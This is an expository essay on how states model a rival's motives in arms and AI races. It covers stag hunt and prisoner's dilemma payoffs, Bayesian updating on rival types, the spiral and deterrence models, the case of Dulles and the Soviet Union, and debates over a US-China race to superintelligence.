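# Modelling a rival's values in strategic competition, and what happens when the model is wrong

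## Games, rival types and beliefs

In a strategic competition, each side's best move depends partly on what the other side wants. In a technology race, the choice is usually whether to build a powerful new system. Most current work on such races concerns artificial intelligence. Neither side can be sure what the other wants, because governments hide their plans and replace their leaders, and a state that wants conquest may buy the same equipment as one that fears being conquered. So each side relies on a model of its rival, which is a belief about what the rival values and how it will act on those values.

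The problem is much older than the technology. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) traces it to Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the alarm this caused in Sparta. The standard policy advice depends on whether the rival is greedy or insecure. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) says that a country facing a greedy state should deter it, which in the case of China and Russia would mean stronger American forces, clear threats and policies that weaken both. If the rival is insecure, the right policy is much less obvious, because the same measures may give it more to fear.

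### One matrix, two games

Game theory can model the problem as a game between two states, A and B. Each must decide whether to build a new weapon (racing) or not (restraint) without first seeing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoff for each combination, and B's payoffs mirror them.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1 | −1 |
| **A builds** | 0.5 | 0 |

The table's layout follows Acemoglu and Wolitzky, who use letters in place of 0.5 and −1. The numbers represent the players' preferences, not money or happiness. The analyst gives an outcome a high number because the player prefers it, and Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, warns against the common mistake of thinking that the player prefers it because its number is high. A player is "rational" if their actions serve their preferences, whether or not they are decent,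 and Slantchev counts Hitler as rational in this sense.

If B holds back, A gets 1 from restraint and 0.5 from building, so A should hold back. If B builds, A gets −1 from restraint and 0 from building, so A should build. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, or pairs of choices from which neither side gains by switching alone. In one, both sides hold back, and in the other, both build. Each side prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, but they can still end up both building.

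This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to catch a rabbit. Every hunter prefers the stag, so he leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. With the numbers above, A will build if it thinks the chance that B will build is more than one in three.

If the payoff for building alone rises from 0.5 to 1.5, perhaps because the weapon would let its sole owner dictate terms, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A now does better by building whether B holds back (1.5 against 1) or builds (0 against −1). The same is true for B, so both sides build and get 0, though each would prefer the 1 it would get if both held back. Reassurance is useless in a single play of this game, because if A were certain that B would hold back, it would take advantage by building. In *Cooperation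 Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) explains that players in a stag hunt have only defensive reasons to defect, while the prisoner's dilemma adds offensive ones. He also notes that if the same two players expect to meet indefinitely, the prisoner's dilemma starts to resemble the stag hunt, since each would give up its power to cheat if the other did the same.

Officials sometimes reason in roughly this way, though not always well. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compares what happens if Britain alone builds, if Russia alone builds, and if both do, and concludes that Britain should build. It never mentions the outcome in which neither builds, which is the top-left cell of the matrix. Without that cell, racing looks like the only sensible choice in either game.

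A matrix like this treats each state as a single decision-maker. Slantchev thinks this simplification is harmless for finding the general conditions under which war becomes possible, but that it could be a serious problem for explaining a particular government's policy, which requires knowing who decides and how.

### Four kinds of rival

The payoffs in the matrix belong to a particular player, and B's real payoffs may not mirror A's at all. A rival's type is its real preferences, which the other side cannot observe directly. Four types matter most in arguments about races, and they differ in how each would respond to restraint and to racing.

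| Rival type | What building alone is worth to it (mutual restraint = 1) | If the other side holds back | If the other side builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | More than any bargain offers | Builds | Builds |
| Self-interested | 1.5 | Builds | Builds |
| Security seeker | 0.5 | Holds back | Builds |
| Principled, conditional | 1.5, which it forgoes | Holds back | Builds |
| Principled, unconditional | 1.5, which it forgoes | Holds back | Holds back |

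Hostile and self-interested rivals behave identically in a single play, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky use only one "bad" type, which always takes the aggressive action. But the two rivals respond differently when the payoffs change. A self-interested rival still prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so inspections or penalties that cut the reward for cheating from 1.5 to below 1 would lead it to choose restraint, but would not change a hostile rival's behaviour.

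The security seeker and the conditionally principled player are also hard to tell apart, until the temptation grows. If a breakthrough made sole possession worth 1.5 to a former security seeker, it would start to behave like a self-interested rival. A principled player would go on holding back for as long as the other side did. (A strict theorist could object that a player who turns down 1.5 cannot really value it at 1.5. For principled players the number has to mean what they would gain in power, money or safety if they set the principle aside.)

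A rival's type may change over time. Jervis points out that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors to it, so a state that judges its rival's current leaders correctly will still have some fear of future ones.

Suppose A now learns that B is building. As the last column of the table shows, this rules out only the type of rival that never builds. A hostile or self-interested B would build, and a security seeker or conditionally principled player would build if it expected A to.

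Jervis had made a similar point about evidence in general in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968). He holds that evidence about a state's intentions almost always permits several interpretations. By intentions he means the ways a state feels it will act across a wide range of future situations. He compares reading them to looking at a ball with one eye, when a nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball cast the same image on the retina. Jervis applied this to two camps among the strategists of his day, one that saw the Cold War as a spiral of mutual fear and one that wanted firm deterrence. He thought they differed mainly in how they perceived Soviet intentions, though each tended to think the other had the wrong values or methods.

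### Beliefs about types, and beliefs about beliefs

Until the late 1960s, game theory offered little help in modelling a rival's values, because it dealt almost entirely with players who knew each other's payoffs. According to Slantchev, the solution came from studies that the US government funded during the Cold War to find methods for analysing Soviet behaviour. These studies culminated in Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967).

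Harsanyi faced an infinite regress. A's choice depends on what it expects B's payoffs to be (a first-order expectation), on what it thinks B expects A's payoffs to be (a second-order expectation), and so on without end. He solved this by imagining that nature holds a lottery before play begins, which assigns each player a type. A type covers both the player's payoffs and how much it knows about the other side. Each player sees only its own type, but both know the odds of the lottery. This turns ignorance about the rules of the game into ignorance about an earlier move in it, which existing theory could handle.

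In its basic form, the device requires both players' beliefs to derive from the same underlying odds. This assumption is hard to justify for two governments that disagree about each other's character. Harsanyi knew this, and extended the theory to players whose beliefs don't meet the condition.

Once a side has assigned a probability to each type its rival might be, it can update those probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each one by how likely that type was to do what the rival has just done, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose A thinks B is hostile with probability 20%, self-interested 30%, a security seeker 40% and unconditionally principled 10%. A then learns that B is building. The hostile and self-interested types would certainly have built, and the principled type would not. The security seeker would have built only if it expected A to build, which A considers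 50% likely. The new probabilities are 29% hostile, 43% self-interested and 29% security seeker (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). A should be somewhat more worried than before, but B is still as likely to be a security seeker as to be hostile.

Now suppose A is convinced that B knows A is peaceful. A security-seeking B would then have had no reason to build, so the same discovery leaves only the hostile type, at 40%, and the self-interested type, at 60%. A has seen nothing more of B's behaviour. Only A's second-order belief, its view of what B believes about A, has changed, and that raises the probability of hostility to twice its initial value.

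Second-order beliefs can also start a race between sides that mostly want peace. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) give each leader a cost of aggression that only that leader knows. Hawks, whose cost is lower than the gain from attacking a peaceful neighbour, always attack. Doves, whose cost is higher than the loss from being caught unprepared, never do. Leaders in between want to do whatever the other side does.

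For example, if the gain is 1, the loss is 6, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 5, then one leader in five is a hawk and none are doves.

- A leader with a cost just above 1 would keep the peace with a peaceful rival, but a one-in-five risk of meeting a hawk is too much for it, as it is for every leader with a cost below 2. So two leaders in five will attack.
- Everyone can work that out, and a two-in-five risk is too much for leaders with costs below 3.
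- The same reasoning then carries off those below 4, and finally everybody.

Every leader attacks, even though four in five would have preferred mutual peace. Doves stop the fear from spreading to everyone. If costs run up to 10 instead, one leader in ten is a hawk and four in ten are doves, and only one leader in five ends up attacking.

### Three ways to be wrong

A side can misjudge its rival in several ways, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three. One is mistrust, by which they mean uncertainty about the other side's preferences or capabilities. Sparta, for example, did not know whether the leaders of Athens wanted to dominate the Peloponnese, or how strong the Athenian navy was. For most purposes, mistrust can be summarized by one number, the probability that the rival is hostile.

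A side may also misread the act itself and take restraint for aggression, as Sparta might have done if a junior Athenian commander had gone further than Athens wished. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this misperception, but "misreading" is the safer term because other writers, including Jervis, use "misperception" mainly for wrong beliefs about motives. Misreading can have a large effect on trust. Suppose 20 rivals in 100 are hostile and always look it, while the other 80 hold back but look hostile 10% of the time. Then 28 look hostile and 20 of them are, so one alarming report raises the probability of hostility from 20% to 71%. If restrained acts looked hostile half the time, the same report would raise it only to 33%. A side that knows its intelligence is poor should therefore give each report less weight.

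The remaining source is misunderstanding, where a side does not know how its rival interpreted its acts or how much the rival now trusts it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the House, which most Americans saw as consistent with the status quo and China saw as a significant escalation. A side that does not realise its act caused alarm will mistake the response for unprovoked aggression. In their model of repeated encounters, two peaceable rivals eventually learn to trust each other if both can see how each act was interpreted. If they cannot, a single misreading may set off a long conflict.

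### Motives, capabilities and the security dilemma

A rival's payoffs depend on what each side can do to the other as well as on its motives, so the game alone can't show whether the rival is driven by greed, as a prisoner's dilemma might suggest, or by fear, as a stag hunt might. Acemoglu and Wolitzky tie the gain from moving first and the loss from moving second to military technology, geography and tactics. A weapon that rewards surprise can raise a leader's payoff for moving first from 0.5 to 1.5, even if the leader's goals have not changed. The payoff of −1 for being the only side to show restraint also varies. In Jervis's version of the stag hunt, a man who will starve unless he eats today goes after the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his friends.

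The American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb centred on this cell of the matrix. Opponents thought the country had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. Two people could therefore agree entirely about what Moscow wanted and still disagree about the programme. For the same reason, Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, treats errors about a rival's capabilities and errors about its intentions as different forms of misperception that can lead to war in different ways.

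Capabilities also make defensive acts look threatening. Jervis defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state can make itself safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Grey saw the British navy as purely protective, but Germany saw that its colonies and trade would be vulnerable to that navy in any quarrel. Jervis adds that Grey was partly right, because Germany did build its fleet against Britain, so the case combines a real threat with a security dilemma.

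The security dilemma depends on uncertainty. Two states that knew each other to be security seekers could both hold back, and a state that knew its rival was hostile would face a conflict rather than a dilemma. Some authors also apply the term to prisoner's dilemmas, but it fits the stag hunt better, because there both sides could get the outcome they most want if each were sure the other would cooperate.

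People who accept this analysis still disagree about what a side should assume when it cannot find out its rival's motives. Some would treat the rival as hostile, because they think misplaced trust does more harm than a needless race. Others would treat it as afraid, because arming against a frightened state can create the threat it was meant to counter. A third group would test the rival instead of assuming, using signals and small concessions that a hostile rival would be unlikely to match. Others hold that a side must keep certain restraints whatever its rival's motives, even if it loses as a result.

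## The case for assuming the rival is hostile

The best-known basis for this position is offensive realism, the theory of the American political scientist John Mearsheimer. *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014) starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, all states have some capacity to attack, none can be certain of another's intentions, survival is their most important goal, and they are reasonably good at pursuing it. Mearsheimer does not claim that most states are hostile, but he concludes that even a small chance of malign intentions makes states fear each other, and that the safest course is to be much stronger than anyone else.

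The argument depends most on its assumption about intentions. In a 2006 interview, *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer accepts that states would have no reason to compete if they wanted only to survive and knew this about each other. He adds that anyone who showed how states can communicate their intentions would deal his theory "a mortal blow".

### Why intentions stay hidden

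*The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato, 2014) gives the fullest argument that states cannot work out a rival's intentions, meaning its plans for threatening or using force. Sebastian Rosato, another realist, holds that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to them. Intentions in this sense differ from a rival's type. A security seeker wants only to be safe, but it might plan to achieve that by eliminating its rivals. So a government could identify its rival's type correctly and still not know whether to expect an attack.

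In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), a policy brief based on the article, Rosato examines the possible clues to a rival's intentions. Even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. A state's broader goals are also hard to establish. Historians with archives and hindsight still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or hegemony. Rosato also doubts that democracy is a reliable sign of peaceful intent, because elected leaders can use their authority and access to information to get round a peaceful public.

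He thinks behaviour is no better a guide. Deep arms cuts might reveal something, but great powers rarely make them because cuts leave them vulnerable. A state could try to buy only defensive weapons, but governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons those were. Joining an institution that forbids aggression proves little if nobody can punish a powerful member for breaking the rules. All these signals are also hard to trust because an aggressor has reason to look peaceful, and even a peaceful state may want to seem dangerous.

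One of the weaker parts of this case is Rosato's main example of ideology failing to produce trust, the First World War. He counts the Kaiser's Germany as a liberal power like Britain and France, and many historians would not. Several weak clues could also justify more trust together than any one of them would alone. Suppose each clue is only 1.5 times as likely to come from a peaceful rival as from a hostile one. One clue would lower the probability that the rival is hostile from 50% to 40%, but five independent clues would lower it to 12%. Rosato rejects this argument in *Against Optimism*. The calculation assumes the clues are independent, and a rival that was hiding its plans might arrange all five.

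Sebastian Rosato's *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) examines five pairs of states that supposedly trusted each other, including Germany and Russia under Bismarck, and Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906. He finds that they were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security as a result. But none of the five pairs went to war in the years he covers, so the cases are better evidence that uncertainty persists between states on good terms than that such states need to plan for the worst.

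### Future leaders and irreversible losses

A government that knew what its rival wanted today would still face the problem Jervis raised, that the next leader may want something else. Mearsheimer goes further and calls future intentions "simply unknowable".

Growing power may also change how a state behaves. Mearsheimer's example is the United States, which in 1783 was a weak country along the Atlantic coast. Over the next seventy years it expanded to the Pacific, largely at the expense of Native Americans and Mexico, and by the end of the nineteenth century it had left the European powers with little influence in the Americas. A European diplomat in 1783 could have learned little about these ambitions from American conduct, because the country was still too weak to act on most of them. Mearsheimer expects a much stronger China to seek similar dominance in Asia, though more through economic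 weight and intimidation than through conquest.

These arguments show only that a rival might be hostile. Whether a state should act as if it is depends on which mistake would do more harm. A state that arms against a peaceful rival wastes money and may lose a friend, but one that trusts a hostile rival may lose its independence, with nobody to appeal to afterwards. Mearsheimer calls this lack of a protector the "911 problem", after the American emergency number. He admits that states which follow his advice will sometimes miss opportunities for peace, but thinks they have no choice if they want to survive.

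In the stag hunt, a side can believe that its rival is very probably peaceful and still favour building. With the payoffs used earlier, it should build once it thinks the chance that its rival will build is above one in three. That threshold falls to about 5% if the loss from being the only side to hold back is 10 instead of 1, and to about 0.5% if the loss is 100.

### Concessions and the 1930s

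So far the argument concerns weapons. A related one concerns bargaining, and Jervis set it out in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) alongside its opposite, the spiral model, in which threats make a frightened rival more aggressive. A course handout based on his chapter, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, explains how concessions can lead to war through two successive mistakes:

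1. A state makes a concession because it expects better behaviour in return. The rival thinks its threats produced the concession, so it makes more threats and more demands.
2. The state eventually changes course and says it will fight. The rival, having seen it give way before, doesn't believe this and goes too far.

The standard example is Nazi Germany. Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938. At Munich that September, Britain and France agreed to let him take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, which he had called his last territorial demand in Europe. He occupied Prague six months later. Britain then promised to defend Poland, but in August 1939 Hitler told his generals that their enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich. He invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain and France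 declared war two days later.

The handout gives conditions under which firmness works better than concessions, and Germany met most of them. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because it will read any concession as weakness. Firmness also works better when a concession would make the rival stronger. The Sudetenland contained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, so giving it up left the rest of the country almost defenceless. But concessions do less harm when the rival's claim is legitimate, and Germany could appeal to the principle of self-determination. That is part of why the Munich agreement looked reasonable to many people at the time.

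The 1930s show the danger of trusting a hostile rival, but one case chosen for its terrible outcome does not show how common such rivals are. According to the handout, some aggressive states, such as Germany under the Kaiser, do not see themselves as aggressors. Concessions may be safer than firmness with such states, because they take firmness for unprovoked malice.

### The argument applied to AI

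In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for winning the AI race in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up so much that a lead of months could decide a military contest. He wrote that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first", with AGI meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He also thought a comfortable American lead would leave more time for safety.

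Company leaders and politicians have made similar arguments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. He has also warned that AI could remove a limit on repression, since autocracies now need people to carry out their orders. Sam Altman of OpenAI has described a choice between an authoritarian version of AI and one led by the United States and its allies. Senator Ted Cruz has said that AI will become a tool of global surveillance if China wins.

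Most of these statements infer what China would do from how it governs. *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* (Shen and Kessler, 2024) does the same at greater length, contrasting American free speech and privacy with Chinese censorship and deference to authority. Rosato, by contrast, thinks a state's domestic character reveals almost nothing about its plans for using force, so he would be just as worried about a democratic China. People who want to win the race often use both arguments, even though Rosato's depends on not knowing the rival's intentions and the first infers them from its values.

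They also describe different dangers. If the Chinese government used AI to conquer other countries, that would be the irreversible disaster on which the worst-case argument depends. If it instead used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, that would be very bad for people in China but would not necessarily threaten anyone else's survival.

The version closest to Mearsheimer's reasoning is about superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of such a system. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal against its critics. They argue that a state with its own superhuman scientists could develop new weapons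 faster than anyone could respond, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. Most military advantages harm the other side in ways it can bear, whereas this one could allow complete domination, so no promise of good behaviour would be enough to reassure a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

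That example creates a difficulty for Aschenbrenner. If no state can trust a rival with superintelligence, then China and Russia cannot trust the United States with it either, and an American attempt to win the race gives them a reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, so they want to stop any one state from winning. They add that a developer with good intentions might still lose control of the system, and those intentions would then protect nobody.

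Their proposal still requires states to judge motives. They recommend a series of escalating threats and acts of sabotage, backed by inspections, and argue that a rival gives "ample confirmation" of its belligerence if it protects its data centres and refuses to negotiate. But a frightened state would also protect its data centres from threatened sabotage. Poor information makes the problem worse. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that states may be unable to see how far a rival has got, and so may escalate by accident. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this danger, with or without their proposal.

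### Dulles and the Soviet Union

The main objection to assuming hostility is that the assumption may become impossible to correct. The classic evidence is a study by the political scientist Ole Holsti of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. *The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) starts from the idea that leaders respond to their image of a situation, which may be inaccurate. Holsti examined how Dulles responded to evidence that contradicted his image of the Soviet Union.

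Holsti analysed Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union using evaluative assertion analysis. In this technique, coders replace the names in a text with neutral symbols so that their own feelings about the country do not affect the scores. They then break the text into simple claims, such as "X breaks its promises", and rate how favourable each claim is and how strongly it is worded. Holsti used the ratings to track Dulles's view of how hostile Soviet policy was, how strong the country was, how successful its policies were, and how good or bad it was overall, and how each of these views changed over time.

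Dulles noticed when Soviet policy became less hostile, but he tended to attribute the change to Soviet weakness and failure, and his overall opinion of the Soviet Union hardly improved. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. Holsti called this way of thinking an "inherent bad faith" model of the enemy. *The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* describes a similar habit in his public arguments, where he could reinterpret any apparent counterexample as support for his view, including the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death.

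Bayes' rule shows the problem with explaining away a rival's concessions. Suppose a peaceful Soviet Union would make a certain concession 80% of the time and a hostile one 40% of the time. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the Soviet Union was hostile should lower that to 33% after seeing the concession. If the observer insists that a hostile state would be just as likely to make it, because it was weak or playing a trick, the estimate stays at 50%. If the observer reasons this way every time, no concession can lower the estimate.

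Holsti's study shows that Dulles's beliefs resisted change, not that they were false. The Soviet Union may sometimes have made concessions because it was weak. Public speeches are also an imperfect record of what a politician thinks. Jervis, who did much to explain how fear can cause conflict, later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls being stunned by this conclusion.

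Dulles was also more flexible than the phrase "inherent bad faith" suggests. In 1955 the Soviet Union offered to withdraw from Austria, its first substantial concession to the West in Europe since the war. Bischof (1992) writes in *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955* that President Eisenhower thought Germany was the real target of the Soviet move, but that Dulles asked for and got authority to negotiate the Austrian treaty. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that both men changed their view of the Soviet Union in 1956, three years after Stalin's death.

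### Acting on the worst case without believing it

Defenders of worst-case planning can reply that Dulles's mistake is avoidable. A homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire, and a government can prepare for an attack while thinking it unlikely. On this view, a government can act as if its rival is hostile while keeping a separate estimate of how hostile the rival is.

In practice, it is hard to separate an estimate of a rival's intent from the precaution of assuming the worst. Schaub (2009) writes in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* that Cold War estimates of an adversary's intent combined an analysis of its capabilities with worst-case scenarios of what it could do with them. Because the precaution had become part of the estimate, planners had no independent estimate for judging when they could relax.

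The insurance comparison also fails because building can provoke a race, whereas buying insurance does not make a fire more likely. The 5% threshold came from a game in which building did not affect the rival's choice and a mutual race did no harm. If a peaceful rival would instead see the building and match it, building would always lead to a race, and the threshold would rise to 9%. If the race were also nearly as bad as defeat (−9 against −10), building would be the better choice only if the rival were more than 91% likely to be hostile. The irreversible loss from misplaced trust is the same in all three cases, so citing that loss alone does not show that racing is the cautious choice.

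Mearsheimer himself weighed the risks of war against the risks of a nuclear-armed Iraq when he opposed the 2003 invasion. His interviewer suggested that uncertainty about the future justified destroying any Iraqi nuclear programme before it could become a threat. Mearsheimer agreed that nobody could be certain, and said that ideally only the United States would have nuclear weapons. But he had preferred containment, even if Iraq acquired them, because he expected the war to be a disaster. He said the same calculation had applied to China and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

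## The case for assuming the rival is afraid

The opposite default is to assume that a rival is arming out of fear, unless there is good evidence that it wants more than safety. People who hold this view think fear explains much of what looks like aggression, and that a state that assumes its rival is hostile will often make it hostile. They can think this without believing that most states are kind.

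The political scientist John Herz, who coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, thought the dilemma could set groups against each other even if none of them was greedy or mistaken. Mearsheimer accepts much of this. As Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out, the "tragedy" in his theory is that competition can force conflict on states that would rather have peace.

In *History and Human Relations* (1951), the British historian Herbert Butterfield wrote that people feel their own fear of the other side vividly but cannot enter into the other side's fear of them, or see why it should be nervous at all. He thought a great war could break out in this way between two powers that were both desperate to avoid one.

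### How a spiral works

Jervis built these ideas into the spiral model in his 1976 book. The model has five steps:

1. A feels unsafe and arms. It knows that it has no plans to attack anyone.
2. A assumes that B knows this too, because A's peaceful intentions seem obvious to A.
3. B does not know it. B sees weapons that could hurt it, and arms in response.
4. A wonders why B is arming when nobody is threatening it, and concludes that B must be planning an attack.
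5. A arms again, and B goes through the same reasoning about A.

The mistake in step 2 causes most of the harm. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is hostile and would certainly arm, and an 80% chance that B is a security seeker. If A understands that its own weapons are frightening, it might expect a security seeker to arm 80% of the time. B's first build-up then raises A's estimate of the probability that B is hostile to 24%, and a second raises it to 28%. But if A thinks a security seeker would have nothing to fear, and would arm only 20% of the time, the same two build-ups raise the estimate to 56% and then 86%.

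Before the First World War, Grey saw the British navy as purely protective, but German leaders feared it would destroy their fleet in harbour without warning, much as it had seized the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. Grey argued in his memoirs, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite, that each side had taken the other's arms purchases as hostile, and that this had driven the arms race.

The two sides in a spiral often disagree about who started it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army, who observed that one side begins the story with a bomb and the other with the invasion that led to the bomb. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare therefore advise states not to sugar-coat the history of their own conduct, and to study how others see it. (Scott Plous's Cold War surveys suggest that American politicians did misjudge Soviet preferences in roughly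 the way the model predicts.)

Better self-knowledge would not prevent every spiral, though. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) showed that a build-up can increase suspicion even if neither state is biased. In the model, each state is unsure whether the other is greedy and whether the other suspects it of being greedy. Greedy states have more reason to build, so a rational observer who sees a state building should trust it less. A state that seeks only security may know this and still be frightened enough to build.

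### How assuming hostility can make it true

Suppose A is in a stag hunt, assumes that B is hostile, and builds. B is really a security seeker, but it sees A building and builds as well. A has predicted B's behaviour correctly but is wrong about B's type. To discover the error, A would have to hold back and see what B did, but that seems too risky to A as long as it assumes B is hostile.

Experience will not correct A's mistake either. If A met a hundred rivals, eighty of them security seekers, all hundred would arm against it, and A might conclude that every state is hostile. A state that races from the start may never receive even the kind of concessions that Dulles received from the Soviets and explained away.

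### When restraint is the safer choice

Glaser argues in *Realists as Optimists* (1995) that restraint can be the better choice even for a state that cares only about itself. He starts from much the same picture of the world as Mearsheimer, in which states must look after their own security, but concludes that cooperation is often the best way to do so. According to Yoder and Haynes's summary in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), he and other optimists reason that a gamble on cooperation may be less risky than a competitive policy that guarantees a spiral with a rival that might have been peaceful.

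Restraint looks better under some conditions than others:

- **The race itself is dangerous.** A state might lose it, or both sides might end up with weapons that leave them less safe than before.
- **Defence is easier than attack.** A state that holds back alone can then still protect itself.
- **Defensive forces look different from offensive ones.** A state can then make itself safer without frightening its rival. (Rosato doubts that this condition often holds.)
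- **The rival's fear is a threat in its own right.** A frightened state may attack a neighbour that it would otherwise have left alone.

The ease of defence can matter more than the rival's likely motives. When a peaceful rival would match any building it saw, and being the only side to hold back meant a loss of 10, building was the better choice once the chance of hostility passed 9%. If good defences reduce that loss to 0.25, the threshold rises to 80%. Glaser and Mearsheimer could therefore agree about how likely a rival is to be hostile and still recommend opposite policies, because they disagree about how much a state would lose if it misjudged the rival.

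### The story of an AI race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks American fears about China could be self-fulfilling in this way. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote this conclusion and largely agree. They do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is publicly talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first.

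Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke made a similar case in The Wire China, writing that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project to build it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose author has worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the subject, adds that China's most comprehensive AI plan never mentions AGI. The plan is mainly about spreading AI through the economy.

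The article also argues that many people who promote the race story benefit from it. In 2017, for example, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. However, the fact that people benefit from such warnings doesn't show that the warnings are false.

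Some evidence suggests that China may be racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that China's skill at putting existing AI to use does not mean it has given up on AGI. A secret government programme would also leave few public traces, so the lack of a visible race is only moderate evidence against one.

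Even if China is not racing now, Rendall and colleagues think it may feel compelled to start if the race story takes hold. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe how each country's spending could look aggressive to the other, and how each could then treat the other's response as proof that the race was real all along. The story can also weaken people in the rival country who favour restraint. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the new American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

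A third mechanism has less to do with fear. If Chinese leaders came to believe Americans who say that AGI will bring lasting dominance, China might start racing for that advantage, and reassurance about American intentions would not stop it. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself calls it plausible that a leading country could at some point make its advantage permanent, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

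The timing of events counts against the self-fulfilling part of the argument. According to Transformer, American companies were using the race story by 2018, and the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. If China was still not visibly racing in October 2026, as Rendall and colleagues argue, then years of apparent hostility had not yet produced the predicted response. Perhaps Chinese leaders never took AGI seriously enough to fear an American lead. In that case a spiral towards superintelligence may still come, but the record so far does not show one.

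Rendall and colleagues' case against racing depends less on China's motives than on the risks of the race itself, and they describe three for the United States. It could lose the race. It could provoke a war, because a state may attack rather than let its rival gain a decisive advantage. People could also lose control of the AI, in which case it would not matter who had built it. This last risk makes Glaser's first condition easier to meet, because it lowers the value to both sides of a mutual race, and even of winning.

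They also recommend that countries share methods for keeping AI under control. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it decided to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of such a weapon, so sharing makes sense even if the rival is hostile. The comparison isn't perfect, because better control methods might also let a hostile state use more powerful AI.

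A country's loss from falling behind is harder to estimate. Arbel and Tokson think leads in AI are short because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. If gaps stay that small and do little harm, a country risks little by showing restraint. But if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months could be decisive, a four-month gap might be too long.

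### Hostile states that pose as frightened ones

If frightened states get gentler treatment, hostile states have a reason to look frightened. Hitler presented his move into the Rhineland as a response to a new pact between France and the Soviet Union. Conciliatory speeches are even easier to fake. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation", according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026). A leader with any of the motives discussed so far could have said the same thing.

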